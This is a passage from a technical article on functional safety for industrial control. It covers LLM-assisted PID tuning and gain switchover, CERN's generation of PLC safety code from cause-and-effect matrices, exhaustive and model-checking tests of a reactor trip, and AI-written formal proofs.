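Each tuning run needs its own limits on overshoot and settling time. The overshoot limit should come from the alarm and trip points, since a 15% overshoot on a large set-point change may be too much. Fixed code should calculate the gain and phase margins. If the LLM gets several tries, the engineer should test the accepted gains on a few cases not used in the tuning.

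Switching to the new gains carries a risk that these simulations may not cover. In Shou and colleagues' simulator, the controller multiplies the accumulated error by the integral gain. In a running loop, that product may be holding the cooling valve at 50%. If an engineer replaced the faulty integral gain of 0.015 with DeepSeek's 0.008, the valve would suddenly drop to about 27% and the reactor would lose nearly half its cooling flow. The simulations don't show this because each one starts from rest. The controller must therefore recalculate its stored integral value when the gains change, so that its output doesn't jump.

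After the switch, someone has to watch the loop long enough to notice a slowly growing oscillation. In half an hour, the swings of the unstable Ziegler-Nichols loop would grow by only about 30%, which an operator could easily blame on a change in the feed. Fixed code should keep monitoring for oscillation after the operator has moved on, and restore the fallback gains if the oscillation persists.

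The previous gains are not always a safe fallback, because the process may have changed since they last worked. A plant should also store a set of gains tested at the worst expected operating point, and switch to manual control or shut down if those fail too. Neither the monitoring code nor the fallback gains should depend on the LLM.

Routine changes can be approved more quickly if the plant reviews the permitted range once under its management of change procedure, then lets a control engineer sign off new gains within it. Gains outside the range, a new model version or an edited prompt would need a new review. The record should contain the old and new gains, the process data, the model and simulator versions, all test results including rejected attempts, and the name of the person who approved the change. If a layer of protection analysis includes failure of the loop, as it does for the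 reactor, a process safety engineer should also confirm that the assumed rate of one failure in ten years is still reasonable.

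## CERN's safety programs generated from a cause-and-effect matrix

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can generate safety programs automatically without a language model. It builds the safety systems on its magnet test benches to IEC 61511 because the large currents and very cold liquids there can injure staff or wreck equipment. *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards* (Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, 2023) describes a generator that turns a table of causes and effects into a program for a safety controller. The generator follows fixed rules, so the same table always gives the same program.

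### The matrix and its rules

In a cause-and-effect matrix, each row is a cause, usually an on-off sensor signal, and each column is an effect, such as closing a valve. The entry where they meet defines how the cause acts on the effect. CERN uses these entries:

| Entry | When the effect occurs |
|---|---|
| X | The cause is active |
| N | The cause is inactive |
| A1, A2 and so on | All causes with the same number are active together |
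| NA1, NA2 and so on | As above, but this cause has to be inactive |
| TON20 | The cause has been active for more than 20 seconds |
| TOF20 | The cause is active, or was active within the last 20 seconds |

Any one entry or complete numbered group in a column is enough to trigger the effect.

Other companies use different rules for their matrices. The international standard IEC 62881 describes a common format, but its scope excludes translation into program code and complex or sequential logic, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Cause and Effect Matrix*. An LLM that drafts a matrix therefore needs the company's own definitions of the entries.

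Under CERN's rules, if the same effect appears in several matrices, any of them can trigger it. This is safe when the effect is "close the feed valve", but if an engineer defined the effect as "allow feed", one matrix could allow feed when another would not.

### From the matrix to the controller

The generator works in four steps:

1. Engineers fill in the matrix in SISpec, a CERN tool that checks it for specification errors.
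2. A Python program translates the matrix into an intermediate model of a ladder diagram.
3. The same program turns the model into a file that Siemens' engineering software can import.
4. The Siemens software compiles the file as a safety program and loads it into the controller.

The intermediate model makes the tool easier to extend. With three kinds of specification and three programming languages, developers would have to write six translations instead of nine.

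The matrix suits clause 12 of IEC 61511 because people who don't program can read it and it leaves little room for interpretation. *Cause-and-Effect Matrix Specifications for Safety Critical Systems at CERN*, by Fernández, Blanco and colleagues, describes an earlier specification for another test bench. The operating requirements filled a table of about 250 rows that mixed values with phrases such as "1 when all conditions fulfilled". The 28 safety functions were in a Word document, from which no tool could generate tests.

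Ladder diagrams suit the clause because they are a limited variability language and match the matrix closely. Contacts in series mean AND and parallel branches mean OR, so each numbered group becomes a row of contacts and each alternative becomes a branch. An engineer can therefore trace every part of the diagram to an entry in the matrix.

Siemens' safety version of the language also excludes floating-point numbers, so a program might store 110 °C as 1,100 tenths of a degree. If the reading were in whole degrees, the threshold would effectively be 1,100 °C, which could be fatal. Checking the program against the matrix wouldn't catch this mistake, because the matrix's causes are on/off values, set after the reading has been compared with the threshold.

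CERN checks each generated program. It has no plans to certify the generator itself, because certification is long and expensive. Software derives test cases and formal properties from the matrix. Engineers then run the tests and use PLCverif to check the properties. These checks can expose a bug in the generator but not an error in the matrix, because the tests and properties would contain the same error.

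Siemens' Safety Matrix software is an alternative that the German inspection body TÜV has certified up to SIL 3, according to CPP's *configuring safety applications*, a trade press report. Fernández and colleagues object that Safety Matrix ties users to a particular software structure and to Siemens' own tools.

Germinario and colleagues tried the generator on SM18, CERN's test facility for superconducting magnets. The specification for one group of benches has more than 350 variables in 19 matrices, from which the tool generated 19 function blocks. A programmer had spent an enormous amount of time writing the existing safety program by hand. CERN planned to install the generated program in a future upgrade, but no public account of its use seems to have appeared since. However, according to *SISpec re-engineering results* (2024), a summer student's report, engineers had already used SISpec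 matrices to specify controller programs that CERN deployed in some experiments.

### Sixteen tests for four signals

Suppose the example reactor's trip has three temperature transmitters and acts when at least two read 110 °C or more. A single faulty transmitter then can't cause or prevent a shutdown. Low cooling-water flow also closes the feed valve. A second valve adds an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction but ruins the batch, so that valve opens only at high temperature.

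| Cause | Close feed valve | Open inhibitor valve |
|---|---|---|
| T1 high | A1, A2 | A1, A2 |
| T2 high | A1, A3 | A1, A3 |
| T3 high | A2, A3 | A2, A3 |
| Flow low | X | |

Written out, the logic is:

```
Hot           := (T1 AND T2) OR (T1 AND T3) OR (T2 AND T3);
CloseFeed     := Hot OR FlowLow;
OpenInhibitor := Hot;
```

Four on-off signals have 16 combinations:

| Row | T1 high | T2 high | T3 high | Flow low | Feed valve | Inhibitor valve |
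|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Open | Closed |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No | Open | Closed |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | No | Open | Closed |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Closed | Open |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed | Open |
| 9 | Yes | No | No | No | Open | Closed |
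| 10 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| 11 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Closed | Open |
| 12 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Closed | Open |
| 13 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Closed | Open |
| 14 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Closed | Open |
| 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Closed | Open |
| 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed | Open |

The outputs depend only on the current inputs, so one test per row covers everything this logic can do. At two seconds per row, the whole set takes about half a minute.

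Every row is worth testing. If an LLM left out the pair T2 and T3 when drafting the first column, the feed valve would be wrong only in row 7. A quick test with normal readings, then all three transmitters high, then low flow would miss the fault.

A whole plant has far too many input combinations to test them all. The bench that Fernández and colleagues describe has 130 digital inputs, which can combine in more than 10³⁹ ways. But one of its SIL 2 functions depends on only six signals, which have 64 combinations. Engineers can test such functions exhaustively, one at a time, as long as they confirm from the program that no other signal affects the result.

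The 16 tests also don't cover how the signals arise. If all three thermocouples burn out and read 0 °C, the inputs match row 1 and the program leaves the feed valve open, as the matrix requires. The SIL 2 function at CERN uses the opposite convention, in which a temperature signal is on while the temperature is normal and off when it is high. A broken wire therefore has the same effect as a high temperature and shuts down the power supply. The reactor could use signals that are on only while a transmitter is healthy and reads below 110 °C. With the matrix adapted to them, the burnout would close the feed valve, but someone still has to put that rule in the safety requirements specification (SRS).

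### A timer and a reset

Now suppose the temperature has to stay high for one second before the trip acts, and the feed valve has to stay closed until an operator presses reset. An LLM might write this for the feed valve:

```
Hot := (T1 AND T2) OR (T1 AND T3) OR (T2 AND T3);
Delay(IN := Hot, PT := T#1S);
IF Delay.Q OR FlowLow THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Reset THEN
    ResetWanted := TRUE;
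END_IF;
IF Tripped AND ResetWanted AND NOT Hot AND NOT FlowLow THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
    ResetWanted := FALSE;
END_IF;
FeedValve := NOT Tripped;   (* TRUE opens the valve *)
```

In a normal test, the valve closes after one second at high temperature, stays closed as the reactor cools, and opens on reset. But three scans are enough to make the program fail, with all temperatures normal throughout:

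| Scan | Flow low | Reset pressed | Feed valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Open |
| 2 | Yes | No | Closed |
| 3 | No | No | Open |

The operator pressed reset while nothing was wrong. The program stored the request and applied it after a later trip, so the valve reopened by itself.

The result now depends on stored values as well as inputs. With a 500-millisecond scan, the timer can be at 0, 0.5 or 1 second. Together with `Tripped` and `ResetWanted`, that gives up to 12 stored states, each with 32 input combinations, or 384 cases. A tester can set only the inputs, and has to find a sequence of them that leads to each state. There are 32,768 possible sequences of three scans and more than 10¹⁵ of ten. A model checker searches the stored states directly. If it were checking that a closed valve may open only in a scan in which someone presses reset, it would return the sequence in the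 table as a counterexample.

Some checkers examine only a fixed number of scans. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) notes that this number must be large enough for the timer to finish. The one-second delay needs at least three scans, and a 30-minute purge timer would need about 3,600.

Timers can also differ between vendors. A standard on-delay timer restarts from zero if its input drops out for a single scan, but some vendors' timers keep the time already counted. If a loose connection interrupted the `Hot` signal every half second, the standard timer would never finish, so the high-temperature trip would never act.

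CERN's published matrix rules include timers but no reset, and Fernández and colleagues recommend the matrix only for logic without memory. A trip normally needs a reset, so the engineer would have to add one separately, preferably with a standard block that the plant has already verified.

### A route for an LLM-drafted trip

An LLM could draft the matrix and leave the program to a fixed generator. The full route would then have eight steps:

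| Step | Who or what does it | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the SRS | Hazard team and safety engineers | No rule for a burnt-out thermocouple | A hazard that nobody thought of |
| 2. Draft the matrix and list the gaps | LLM | A requirement too vague to enter in a cell | Its own misreading of a requirement |
| 3. Review the matrix against the SRS | A competent person who had no part in the draft | The missing pair T2 and T3 | A wrong trip point in the SRS |
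| 4. Produce the program | Fixed generator, with a check of its output | A NOT lost in translation | A wrong matrix, translated correctly |
| 5. Check properties written from the SRS | An engineer who has not seen the matrix, and a model checker | A valve that reopens without a reset | A requirement that everyone misread |
| 6. Test on the actual controller | Test engineers | Swapped terminals or a slow response | A sequence that nobody tried |
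| 7. Assess functional safety | Independent assessors | Missing test records, or a reviewer who also wrote the prompts | A fault in a part they did not sample |
| 8. Run proof tests in service | Plant staff | A seized valve or a drifting transmitter | A program error in conditions the test does not create |

Only step 1 is likely to catch a trip point set too high in the SRS, because the later steps check the work against the SRS.

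The review in step 3 is a weak check if the reviewer accepts entries in the finished matrix because they look plausible. For a trip with a high SIL, the reviewer could instead fill in a blank matrix from the SRS, and a short program could list the differences between the two matrices. This would take minutes for the reactor, whose matrix has only eight cells.

If the LLM writes the program instead of the matrix, engineers can't rely on a generator in step 4 and have to verify the whole code against the matrix for every new draft. They can check logic without memory by running every combination of inputs, as in the 16 rows, but they need a model checker for a program with timers and resets.

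Step 5 goes beyond CERN's automatic checks by deriving the properties from the SRS. Checking the property "If any two transmitters read high for one second, the feed valve is closed" would expose the missing pair, whereas checking one generated from the faulty matrix would not. An engineer could use a second LLM to draft these properties, but both models may misread the SRS in the same way, so a person should at least compare each property with the SRS.

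Lopez-Miguel and colleagues divided the work similarly at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program they checked keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams, and it has too many possible configurations to test exhaustively. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. For example, one requirement switched an output on and another switched it off, with no rule for which took priority when both applied. An LLM would probably choose a priority without mentioning it.

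The GSI project also shows why step 6 is still needed after a proof. The program used Siemens blocks whose inner code is secret, so the verifiers had to write their own model of one that monitors whether equipment has responded to a command. They simulated the block over six scenarios of 25 cycles each and wrote about 100 lines of code that reproduced the results. The proof therefore relies on the real block behaving like the model in every other situation. Tests on the actual controller run the real block instead of the model. In the oil and gas industry, Prati, Farines and de Queiroz built a prototype that sets a controller's inputs automatically and reports when its outputs violate the matrix.

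Proof tests should also start at the sensor where possible, because sending the controller a simulated 110 °C signal does not test the thermocouple.

### How much work is left for the LLM

In this approach, people write the requirements, the LLM fills in the cause-and-effect matrix, and fixed code generates the program from it. For the reactor's four rows, the LLM adds little, because checking its draft would take about as long as filling in the matrix by hand.

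Drafting and cross-checking make up a larger share of the work on a project like SM18. In *Towards the Optimization of the Safety Life-Cycle for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Fernández, De Assis and colleagues call development under IEC 61511 "a long and costly process" and list software verification, reports and traceability between phases among its main challenges. An LLM could compare 350 variable names with the terminal list, link each requirement to its matrix entries and flag requirements that no property covers. An engineer can quickly confirm or dismiss each finding.

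The generator already saves engineers from writing the code by hand, so the case for adding an LLM depends on how much time it could save on the paperwork and the checks. The CERN papers don't report how many hours these tasks take.

LLMs have already drafted properties, or statements of what a program must do, for real safety programs. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues translated the function block diagrams of 13 program units from a train's brake control into Python, and an LLM drafted properties for each unit. Many of the first drafts failed, and the researchers revised them by hand until a proof tool accepted all 13. Each final proof took 22 to 32 seconds of computing time. Six units kept their full logic, while the rest relied on simplified models.

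Some of those proofs may establish less than they seem to. In one example printed in the paper, the function under test returns the formula it is supposed to satisfy, so the proof would succeed whatever the real brake program did. The printed timer model expires as soon as its input turns on, so it can't show that a delay is long enough. The reviewer has to read what the tool proved, which may take far longer than 30 seconds.

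### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification is still uncommon in the process industry. *Working Together for Safer Systems* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues) attributes this mainly to its complexity and the need for experts. AI has begun to reduce that obstacle. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that LLMs suit this work because a small, trustworthy checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model's wrong attempts do no harm as long as it eventually finds a proof that passes.

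Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

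In Theorem's project *lf-lean*, AI models translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six very difficult statements. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people 2.75 years of work, so by this rough comparison, the project reduced human effort several hundredfold. The two days don't include building the system that set the models their task.

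The library proofs started from test programs that already came with the libraries and feed them large numbers of unusual inputs. Software turned these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

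A reactor trip set at 1,100 °C would meet that guarantee. Limited variability languages already prevent many memory errors, and a program can run without crashing even if its trip never acts. The plant needs a proof that the program meets the SRS. In a closer example from OpenNET's report, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of a compression method conforms to the method's published standard. That standard had been in use for decades, whereas every trip needs a new specification.

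In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of Runtime Verification, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. For small trips, constructing the proof was seldom the bottleneck anyway. A model checker can check 384 cases almost instantly, but it can't determine whether one second is the right delay.

Proofs that take less work could help more with the software around the trip. A controller vendor could prove its secret function blocks correct, so that plants would no longer have to reconstruct them from simulations. Proofs of machine code also remove the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program. A vendor would need a model of its own controller as exact as the model used in that proof.

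CERN's generator would be another good candidate, because the rules for the matrix entries already define a correct translation. The specification would come from the source, as in Theorem's translation project. One proof covering every possible matrix could replace much of the checking in step 4, though people would still have to check that the matrix entries are right.
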